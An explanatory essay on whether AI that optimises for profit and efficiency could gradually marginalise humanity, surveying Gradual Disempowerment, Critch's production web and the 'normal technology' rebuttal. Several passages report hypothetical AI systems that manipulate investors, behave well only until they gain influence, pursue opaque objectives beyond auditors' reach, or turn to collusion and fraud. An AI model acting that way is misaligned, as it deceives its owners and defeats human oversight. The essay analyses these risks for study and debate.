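# Could AI that optimises for profit and efficiency marginalise humanity? The arguments and the evidence

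## What the question is

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), marginalisation means that people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Most research on the dangers of AI has focused on machines that turn on their makers or people who use AI as a weapon. Newer research looks at ordinary incentives. Firms and governments compete, AI does a growing part of their work for less money, and people could lose a little economic and political influence with each sensible decision. The best-known account of this idea is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and by October 2026 the idea had reached general news in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). 80,000 Hours, in a guide for people choosing a career that is also called *Gradual disempowerment*, describes the problem as potentially very important but is very uncertain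 how likely it is.

### An example

An imaginary insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers at $60,000 a year each. It buys an AI system that settles most claims for $12 million a year, keeps 100 handlers for the difficult ones, and saves $42 million a year. It cuts its premiums and draws customers from its rivals, who then buy similar systems. With few people left to manage and software assigning and checking the work, the insurer lets most of its managers go too. Next it puts its repair estimates, legal letters and call centre out to tender. The cheapest bids come from suppliers that have also replaced most of their staff with AI, and people who work for the losing bidders lose their jobs because of another company's decision. The insurer's directors remain and can still overrule the system, but doing so usually costs money, and after some years none of them can explain how the company prices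 a policy.

Every step raised profit, and policyholders gained too. Nobody in the story broke a law or wished anyone harm. 80,000 Hours likewise argues that early adopters in general experience success, and that competitors follow because of it.

The disputed claim is that when most firms and many public offices take these steps, people as a whole could lose their influence over the economy and politics, even though no machine seizes power and nobody intends the result. The claim contains two separate propositions. The first is that AI will come to do most work better or more cheaply than people. The second is that people's influence depends on their doing that work. Much of the disagreement comes from people who accept the first and reject the second.

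### What the claim is not

This question is separate from whether AI will take over. In takeover accounts, a system acquires aims that its makers did not want, perhaps hides them, and then acts to seize control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, makes the same distinction between sudden seizure and an accumulation of smaller disruptions. The insurer's software has no hidden aims and does what the insurer bought it to do. If inspectors tested every AI system in the economy for deceit and all of them passed, the inspectors still would not know whether people were losing influence.

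Misuse is also a separate problem. When a person uses AI to break into a hospital's computers or design a pathogen, the harm follows from that person's purpose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts dangers by their features, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. The boundary blurs when AI concentrates power. A leader who uses AI to stage a coup is misusing it, while an owner who grows immensely rich because rivals cannot keep up may not be, but both could end up with a great deal of power over everyone else.

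The third related problem is ordinary unemployment. When tractors replaced farm hands, the farm hands or their children found work in factories and later in offices. Tractors did one kind of work, and people remained better than any machine at many others. AI would marginalise people only if it also took the new jobs as they appeared, or left people only with work that earns very little. A rise in unemployment is weak evidence of marginalisation by itself, since recessions also raise unemployment. Full employment would not refute the claim either, because everyone could have a job that gave them no influence, even if they went on strike.

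### Profit and what people want

Profit is what a firm takes in minus what it spends. A firm optimises for profit when it picks the available option with the highest expected profit. No real firm always does this, because managers have habits, loyalties and limited information, and the law forbids some profitable things. Competition still pushes firms in that direction, because a firm that passes up a saving may lose customers to one that takes it. An AI system can optimise for profit more literally if its developers trained it with profit as the score or if a user tells it to earn as much as it can. Efficiency means getting more output from the same inputs. It also matters to bodies that earn no profit, such as armies and tax offices, which compete on it or at least come under pressure to improve it.

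Profit usually tracks what people want. Suppose a loaf costs a baker $2 to make and sells for $3, and a customer would have paid up to $5. The baker gains $1 and the customer gains $2. Because the customer can choose not to buy, the baker earns money only by making something that a person values above its price.

But firms profit only from meeting the wants of people who can pay. Most people have money because they or someone in their family works, or because they draw a pension or benefit funded by past or present wages. Wages therefore link firms' pursuit of profit to people's needs, but no single firm has much reason to protect that link. The insurer's 900 dismissed handlers used to spend their pay on rent, groceries and cars, and only a little of it on the insurer's premiums, so most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

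What is profitable already doesn't always match what people want. One reason is externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one who decides. A factory that saves $1 million by letting waste into a river adds the full $1 million to its profit, even if the waste does $3 million of damage to fisheries downstream. Another reason is monopoly. A town's only baker may charge $4.50 for a loaf that costs $2 to bake, so a customer who values it at $4 goes without. Governments respond with pollution rules and competition law. How well markets serve people therefore depends partly on the state's willingness to correct them, which is one reason the dispute over AI so quickly becomes political.

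### Terms

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep economies and governments serving them. Explicit influence works through deliberate acts such as voting, buying and striking. Implicit influence exists only because a system cannot run without people. A hospital that treats its nurses badly enough will lose them and have to close wards, and that risk restrains the hospital even if no nurse intends to influence it. The two often overlap. A strike, for example, is deliberate but works only where the employer needs the strikers.

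Humanity could lose influence to different degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but steer a shrinking share of the economy, culture and state. For example, if a household's income doubles while the economy grows tenfold, the household is richer but its share of the economy falls to a fifth of what it was. Opinions differ on how bad this would be, and 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions might look like a utopia, in which people flourish in a society managed for them by benevolent AI systems.

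Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy's measured output is high. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a flowchart of this outcome, in which AI use spreads, people lose the jobs that supported them, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. National output could still rise, because automated firms would be selling chips, electricity and services to one another. A former clerk might be unable to pay the rent because a data centre operator had outbid everyone else for the land.

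An aligned AI reliably does what the person or organisation it serves wants. If the insurer tells its system to settle valid claims at the lowest cost, and the system does so without faking records or hiding its errors, it is aligned with the insurer, but not necessarily with the claimants or the former staff.

Three economic terms describe who gets paid for what. The labour share is the part of national output that workers receive as wages and benefits. If a country produces $100 billion and its workers receive $60 billion, the labour share is 60 percent. In most rich countries it is somewhat more than half. Capital means things people own that yield income, such as shares, land, buildings and data centres. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in an insurer owns a little capital, and gains a little when the insurer cuts its wage bill. Compute is the computing capacity on which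 AI runs. Economists treat it as a scarce input, like labour, because a chip that is processing insurance claims cannot be used to search for new drugs at the same time, so somebody has to decide which use is worth more.

### How far AI has come

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress with what it calls a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it records how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each model's results showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It is measured in human time, and the model is usually several times faster. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that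 its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, which multiplies it eightfold in a year. This doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either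 way.

An 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do everything a professional does in an 8-hour day. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire with no background on the project could do, and notes that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Models are weaker at such work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The insurer's story is therefore more plausible today for the claims handlers than for the directors.

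### Where the views part

Three views of the outcome dominate the debate. The first is that competition would push people aside, because firms and states that kept people in costly roles would lose out to those that did not. The second is that markets and institutions would keep people in charge, because people would still own the machines, make the laws and choose what to buy. The third is that power would become concentrated, with a few people keeping control and most losing it.

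Part of the disagreement is about whether human work would keep its value. Economists who think it would cite comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain by trading what it is least bad at. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. The principle does not show whether people's wages would cover food and rent.

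People also disagree about the effect of market competition. It might weed out AI systems that serve themselves at their customers' expense, as it tends to ruin dishonest shops, or it might favour them if customers cannot tell. A related question, which researchers can test by experiment, is whether AI systems told to maximise profit keep to methods their owners would approve of or go on to collusion and fraud.

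People also disagree about how much governments depend on those they govern. A rentier state gets its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. If other states came to get most of their revenue from taxing AI firms, they might be in a similar position, with less need to keep their citizens productive or content. Voters and courts might prevent that, but people disagree about how much of their power depends on the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

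The question also concerns control over delegated decisions. Many proposals for safe automation rely on a human in the loop, a person who must approve, or can stop, an automated decision. The insurer's directors fit that description because they have the authority to refuse what the system recommends. The disagreement is over whether people in their position would understand enough to use that authority, and whether their companies could afford for them to use it.

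## The case that competition would push people aside

Those who expect competition to marginalise humanity think AI would leave companies needing almost no people, whether as executives or call-centre workers, while the economy kept growing. They also think no company or country could stop this alone.

### How the idea developed

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander made an early version of this argument in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers include a mother driving her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, and each change raises profit. An automated investment fund buys the company,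 and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories, and show the usual signs of growth, without benefiting anyone.

Alexander himself raised the objection that every chain of sales should end with a human buyer, because the first companies exist to sell things to people and their suppliers exist to sell things to those companies. Every chain of investments should likewise end with a human shareholder. He could see exceptions arising only by accident. A company that makes mining robots and accepts steel as payment might trade forever with a steel company that accepts robots, whether or not anyone else wanted either product. Small errors might also add up. If 100 layers of companies stood between a mine and the public, and each layer preserved 99 percent of the next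 one's goals, only about 37 percent of the public's goals would survive. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could form.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a different mechanism in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning improves by trial and error against a score, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A company can test thousands of ways to persuade a customer to buy, but it cannot use the same method to help her work out whether the purchase would make her life better. Profit is a measurable stand-in for serving customers, and for a while firms earn more by serving them well. As AI gets better at finding ways to make a profit, Christiano expects those ways to include manipulation, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors would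 still own the companies on paper, but their AI advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was having the effects they wanted.

Christiano also described a more sudden ending, in which some AI systems behave well only to gain influence and stop doing so once they no longer need to. He expected both problems if developers fail to align AI with what its users intend.

### The production web

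Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the most detailed story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins when researchers publish a method that lets software understand language and make plans. Technology companies use the method to build management assistants, which read a firm's accounts, messages and work schedules and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct staff and even settle quarrels without them. Firms in nearly every industry buy it, some replace their chief executives with it, and firms that automate less fall behind.

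Automated firms reply faster and can negotiate more deals at once, and they begin to trade heavily with one another. Some supply materials, land, buildings and electricity, and others run factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they need nothing from outside companies. Critch calls this group the production web. One of its members then develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the group's workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

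At first the public benefits because the companies sell many goods at very low prices. But banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records that would show what the companies are doing. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. Lawsuits fail because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, everyone depends on the factories, which are also well defended. The companies then use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which the machines need.

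Critch told the story several ways. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or decline. All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure to produce more drives each of them, no matter who carries out a particular step. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. So correcting one AI system or closing one company would not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the pressure itself. Critch thought they could, and noted that competition has sometimes raised standards in an industry.

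In Critch's story, the companies officially aim to produce as much as possible, but he describes their true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from the software's early training. The software no longer does what the owners want, or at least nobody can tell whether it does.

### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann, Turan, Krueger and Duvenaud argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. Their argument has six claims.

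1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems serving them through both explicit and implicit influence. The implicit kind is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A boycott, for example, matters less when the boycotters have little to spend.
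4. The systems already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that profits from addictive games, for example, could use AI to test far more ways of making them addictive.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make another worse. A company can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that increase its profits.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, the result could be marginalisation, and in the end people might be unable to feed themselves.

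Much of the argument's force comes from the third claim. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and that workers have received about 60 percent of its output for over a century. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. Firms and governments have often treated people terribly, but even the worst of them needed living workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," said David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic, in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026.

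The paper applies this reasoning to culture too. In the past, a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, spread and respond to much of what circulates, a harmful belief could outlast the people it harms. The paper's evidence for this is slight. Its main example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows a cultural pattern spreading partly through machines, but the harm was small, and people did most of the posting.

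### Why firms would keep adopting AI

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that would push the economy in this direction. The most familiar is competitive pressure, which they expect to make firms hand decisions as well as tasks to AI. A firm that waits for a manager to approve each investment or supplier may lose the deal to one that lets software decide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, expects workers to compete at first against teams of people and AI, and only later against AI alone. Such a team still includes a person, but it can often work faster if that person checks less. Duvenaud doubts that goodwill towards people would change much. He argues that once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that let a human operate would look reckless.

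AI labour is also easier to expand than human labour. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the compute it runs on. Investors therefore have reason to favour businesses that can grow without recruiting. Such growth can reduce people's role in the economy even if nobody is dismissed. A firm with 100 employees and 100 AI agents that adds another 900 agents still has all its staff, but they now do a small part of its work.

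The authors use the term "governance gaps" for differences in how the law treats workers and machines. Employers of people have to observe minimum wages and safety rules and pay social contributions, and few such costs apply to AI. Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 and the employer owes another 10 percent in contributions. An AI system that does the same work for $63,000 costs more than the clerk's wage but saves the employer $3,000. A government could remove that advantage by changing its taxes, but the authors worry that AI would spread faster than governments revise their rules.

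The last incentive, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, operates before AI can do the job. A medical student who expects software to read X-rays in ten years has a reason to choose another speciality. If enough students do the same, hospitals run short of radiologists and have to buy the software, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling. Companies face the same choice about training their staff, and Duvenaud expects investors to question putting money into human skills that will earn less than machines.

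Wages would become a tiny part of national output, but people might still live comfortably on dividends or government payments while AI made most of the decisions, a situation called relative disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks it could last a long time, with excellent services at very low prices and little pressure to take anything more from people.

### From comfort to scarcity

On this argument, the trouble would come when the machine economy grew so large that it ran short of something people also need, such as land or energy. Because AI is easy to copy, the economy could double many times on a planet of fixed size. The incentives that made people unnecessary would still operate, and competition would move land and power to whatever use earned the most. Regulators who had fallen behind might fail to reserve enough of either for people. After decades without investment in human skills, few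 people would know how to run a farm or a power station if the automated suppliers stopped serving them.

A falling share of income could cause real hardship even when household income rises. Suppose a region has 100 hectares of land. Households have 90 percent of the region's income, automated firms have the rest, and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, so the households get 90 hectares. If total income then grows twentyfold while the households' income only doubles, the households have 9 percent of the income and can afford 9 hectares. Many goods may be cheaper, but the households have a tenth as much land to live on and grow food. Even if they spent twice as large a fraction of their income on land as the firms did, they would get only about 17 hectares.

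Kulveit and colleagues expect supply chains to make this worse. Factories that make fertiliser, medicines or tractor parts need enough customers to cover their costs. As households became a smaller part of the market, these factories could earn more by supplying machines instead. Goods that need a lot of land, energy or material would become expensive first, and some might later stop being sold. Products that need only cheap computation would stay plentiful, so a person might have endless entertainment in a virtual world and still be unable to buy enough food. The problem would also be hard to correct if markets had become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow.

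Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, objected that people would surely have reserved part of the Earth for themselves by then. He argued that the planet is tiny compared with the resources of space, so machines would give up little by leaving it alone. Duvenaud answered that such a bargain needs someone who can make it on behalf of everyone. A city with a single government can decide to protect the forest where its monkeys live, but if the city grows one plot at a time, some neighbour would always gain by clearing the next few trees.

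### Why one system might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can sway the governments that are supposed to restrain them, and the public opinion that is supposed to restrain both. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to do this. Measures that protect people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If a state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. If it restricts propaganda made by AI, it gains control over what voters hear. Meanwhile, companies adopt AI for profit, armies for security and lonely people for companionship, so people's influence over the economy, the state and culture might weaken all at once. A country that refused to join in could keep its citizens influential but still fall behind, in which case the most powerful economies would be those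 whose people had the least say.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that every feedback loop in this account strengthens the danger. Societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses change. Workers organise, voters turn on governments, and people act on the effects they expect from a technology long before those effects arrive. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power would be used against such resistance, but they don't estimate how strong either force would be. Their account therefore shows how a decline could reinforce itself, but not that it would overcome the opposition. Duvenaud expects protest, though he thinks governments under competitive pressure would suppress it.

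### What competition alone would do

Competition alone explains why firms would adopt AI that does a job as well as a person for less money, as long as the law allows it and customers will not pay extra for human work. It can also explain why automated firms would trade mostly with one another, but that trade need not exclude people. For example, steel mills sell to carmakers and hardly ever to households, but households drive the cars and own some of the firms' shares.

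It is harder to explain why firms that no longer need workers would stop serving people. Suppose a company in the production web makes a profit of $1 billion. If people own and control the company, they can take the money as dividends and spend it on food, so farmers will have a reason to sell to them. Likewise, if households in the region with 100 hectares own the automated firms, they receive the firms' income and can use it to outbid anyone for the land. They lose the land only if AI systems hold the wealth themselves, the owners have stopped steering their firms, or a few other people own the firms. The third case is power concentration, and competition by itself does not cause either of the first two.

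Owners could slowly fall behind just by spending money. Suppose investments return 10 percent a year. A fund that reinvests everything grows about 117-fold in 50 years, while a family that spends a tenth of its returns becomes about 74 times richer. The family's wealth falls by more than a third relative to the fund's, but the family is still far richer than when it started. The example also assumes a fund that never pays anything out to a person, which again raises the question of who owns or controls it.

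*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a later story in which AI systems do hold wealth. People befriend humanoid robots, and a debate over the robots' moral status leads more and more governments to grant them legal rights. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They earn and spend money, and soon outnumber human voters. Solar panels for machines replace farmland because they are more profitable than crops, and most people starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a future to avoid, not as inevitable. If the robots had remained property, their earnings would have gone to their owners, so the outcome depends heavily on the early decision to grant them legal rights.

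Kulveit and colleagues are less definite about this premise. They expect AI systems to command a growing share of resources and suggest that some may in effect own themselves. Duvenaud argues that a ban on AI property would not last, because the most productive and persuasive beings in a society would eventually get round it. Some legal scholars already want to give AI agents a formal place in business. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal entity for them, the A-corp, and considers the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. It replies that the gains from automation will go somewhere regardless, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. This defence works only if governments keep answering to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

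The earlier stories also include the alternative premise, that owners stop directing their businesses. In Christiano's version the advisers deceive the investors, and in Critch's the software pursues objectives that nobody can read. Both are failures of alignment, since an owner who asked aligned AI for dividends would receive them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on owners who could give new instructions but do not, perhaps because automated business is too fast and complex for them to judge, or because interfering would cost them money. An aligned fund whose owner once told it to maximise growth might keep reinvesting for decades because nobody had told it to stop. This is possible, but a great many owners would have to neglect their own interests for a long time, even as food and land prices rose.

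Duvenaud's historical example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. The comparison is imperfect, because owning land did not give aristocrats a stake in the new factories, as shares in AI companies would give people a stake in the new wealth. Duvenaud replies that most people cannot easily buy such shares while leading AI companies remain privately held. But he admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would ever stop collecting a small income from the machine economy. Even a small share of that economy could be a large income, since 0.1 percent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's would equal everything the world now produces.

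### How likely proponents think it is

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of eventual disempowerment "substantial" but do not put a number on it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, although they believe people can still intervene. They also quote a bolder 2024 forecast by Critch, who saw an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and go extinct as a result, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across the board). He placed four-fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

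In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. This is an estimate of the value humanity would lose on average from alignment failures of every kind, so it cannot be compared directly with Critch's probability of extinction.

In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. By doom he meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not everyone has died. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave one figure for both, so it is not his probability that markets alone would marginalise people. He said the most likely course was gradual disempowerment followed by something faster, such as a coup or a failure of alignment. The estimate also depends on his values, because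 he expects competition to replace people with beings that care about growth and little else. He said it would fall to 5 or 10 percent if he regarded a world of flourishing competitors as a good outcome.

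## The case that markets and institutions would keep people in charge

One can accept that AI will do much of today's work and still doubt that people would lose control of the economy. On this view, machines would keep producing what people pay for. Firms would adopt AI slowly enough for laws and habits to adjust, courts would hold someone responsible for what it did, and people who were losing out would organise. The best-known work on this side is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies, and that its effects will take decades to spread. Those effects need not be minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They offer this as the median outcome and put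 no probability on it.

### Buyers and owners are people

An automated carmaker still has to sell its cars. It loses money if nobody wants them, however cheaply its robots work, so its customers influence it even if they don't know how it runs. Shoppers already influence factories they could not manage themselves. Shareholders have more direct influence because they can replace the directors. Alexander's reasoning about chains of sales implies that consumers have some influence even over firms that sell only to other firms.

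Automation does not remove spending power from the economy as a whole. If a country produces $100 billion of goods and services, and AI cuts its wage bill from $60 billion to $20 billion while output and prices stay the same, the other $40 billion goes to the owners of the machines. The country's total income is still $100 billion, enough to buy everything it produces. Firms could therefore automate most jobs without a general collapse in sales.

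Automation would change whose spending guides production. Suppose the country has 10 million households that share the wages equally, and 1 million of them own all the capital. Before automation, the 9 million households without capital receive $54 billion, more than half of all income. Afterwards they receive $18 billion, less than a fifth. Firms that make what customers will pay for would then have good reason to make fewer family cars and more of whatever the other million households want, including more machines. If wages vanished, most people would influence production only through what they owned or what the state paid them. Demand would keep some people in charge, but how many depends on who receives the income from capital.

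Buying also gives customers only crude control over companies. A driver who picks the cheapest policy from the automated insurer gets what she wants, but has no say in whether the insurer keeps its staff, lobbies for a weaker regulator or hands its pricing to software. Customers could be well off and get all the goods they want from an economy they no longer steer, which is relative disempowerment.

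### Adoption takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages of AI progress that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, which people and firms adopt. Use then spreads through society as organisations, customs and laws adapt to the technology. The first stage can happen very fast, while the later ones take decades.

People who make this case cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity, and factory owners saved little by installing it. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line. To do that, firms had to hire, train and organise workers differently, and they could learn how only by experiment.

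Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models are harder to test. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

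Some knowledge also comes only from practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of trial and correction, but it took more than two decades, because safety limited how many cars makers could put on the road at each stage. Firms that want AI to do office work have a milder version of this problem, because their staff never wrote down much of what they know and each firm may have to teach the system separately.

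Usage figures give the argument some support. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is too old to show how much work AI does now, but it shows that many people can use a technology without depending on it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the argument for a period when models are much stronger. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

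Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change people's work more than eliminate it. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs involved manual labour, whereas factory workers now spend much of their time setting up, watching and correcting machines. Similarly, a growing share of jobs would consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even AI as capable as people would not make a "truly post-human bureaucracy" possible.

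People can check AI systems without approving every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring such approval usually ends with people approving everything automatically, or with careful firms losing to less careful ones. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and automatic cut-offs like those that regulators imposed on stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices. They expect market forces to be the main reason firms keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

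The commercial reason for keeping human checkers lasts only while they catch more errors than they introduce. If an automated claims system made one mistake in 10,000 decisions, and its human checkers wrongly overruled it once in 1,000, the checkers would cost money and make the results worse, so an insurer would need some motive other than profit to keep them.

A slow process can still finish. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and a country that automated a tenth of its jobs each decade would have automated half of them after 50 years. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on the change being quick. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. People still did the planning when electric motors replaced muscle, but AI may do the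 planning as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have ruled out the later stages. Their forecast covers a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they say "We do not know" about what comes after that. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because one describes the next few decades and the other describes where the incentives lead if nothing stops them. Delay is still valuable because it gives people time, while employers and governments still need them, to change tax law, spread ownership or strengthen regulators.

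### Somebody has to answer for the machine

Liability law, which decides who pays when someone suffers harm, can give firms a reason to keep AI under control. Imagine a trucking company that could save $40 million a year by switching to self-driving trucks, but the trucks would cause $60 million a year of damage to other road users. The company would automate if the victims bore the damage, but if courts made it pay, automating would lose it $20 million a year, so it would keep its drivers or invest in better software.

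Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation is usually how industries escape a race to the bottom. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and clothing factories once competed by neglecting safety, because customers and workers could not easily judge the danger and the firms did not bear its full cost. The races ended when regulation made the firms bear that cost. They think self-driving cars follow the same pattern. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, leads in safety. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture.

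These companies are a small sample, and a regulator imposed Cruise's penalty. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that without enough regulation and clear standards, such companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly. The cars are therefore decent evidence that supervised markets would keep people in charge, but only weak evidence that markets would do so alone.

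Insurers can strengthen the incentive. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares AI insurance with motor insurance, where insurers advise customers on driving and charge careful drivers less. Insurers could likewise charge AI developers less if they met safety standards, and compulsory insurance would guarantee victims at least some compensation. In many industries, firms want insurance because of liability rules.

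Liability works best when a harm has an obvious cause. After a car crash, investigators can often trace the fault, and the carmaker's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation software does, competitors made their feeds more like TikTok's to keep up, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. It would be even harder to blame anyone for marginalisation, because no single firm's decision would cause it.

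Regulators may also be unable to examine what they regulate. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes how a bank's scorecard used to be a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same. An inspector could read it, trace each factor to the bank's documents and ask why the bank used it. A bank may now rent its model from another company, and the model changes continuously and does not behave in a fixed way. A court could still make the bank pay for a bad decision, but neither the bank nor the inspector could easily have foreseen it.

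Governments might also relax their rules to help their own firms win. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this less likely than talk of an AI race suggests, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, whose dangers were local. In many countries, a public backlash badly damaged the nuclear power industry. However, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and that is where governments would find restraint hardest.

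Liability law gives firms' owners a reason to stay in control of their machines, but it gives nobody else control. Even a perfect version would protect people only from injury, not from losing bargaining power. Suppose the trucking company improves its software until crashes cost just $10 million a year. It pays every victim in full, still gains $30 million, and lets its drivers go. The drivers generally have no claim, because liability law doesn't cover losing a job to a safer machine, and they can no longer stop deliveries by refusing to drive.

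### People push back

The drivers could still organise, vote and protest. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out such resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he makes the same criticism of a scenario by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build on one another until society collapses.

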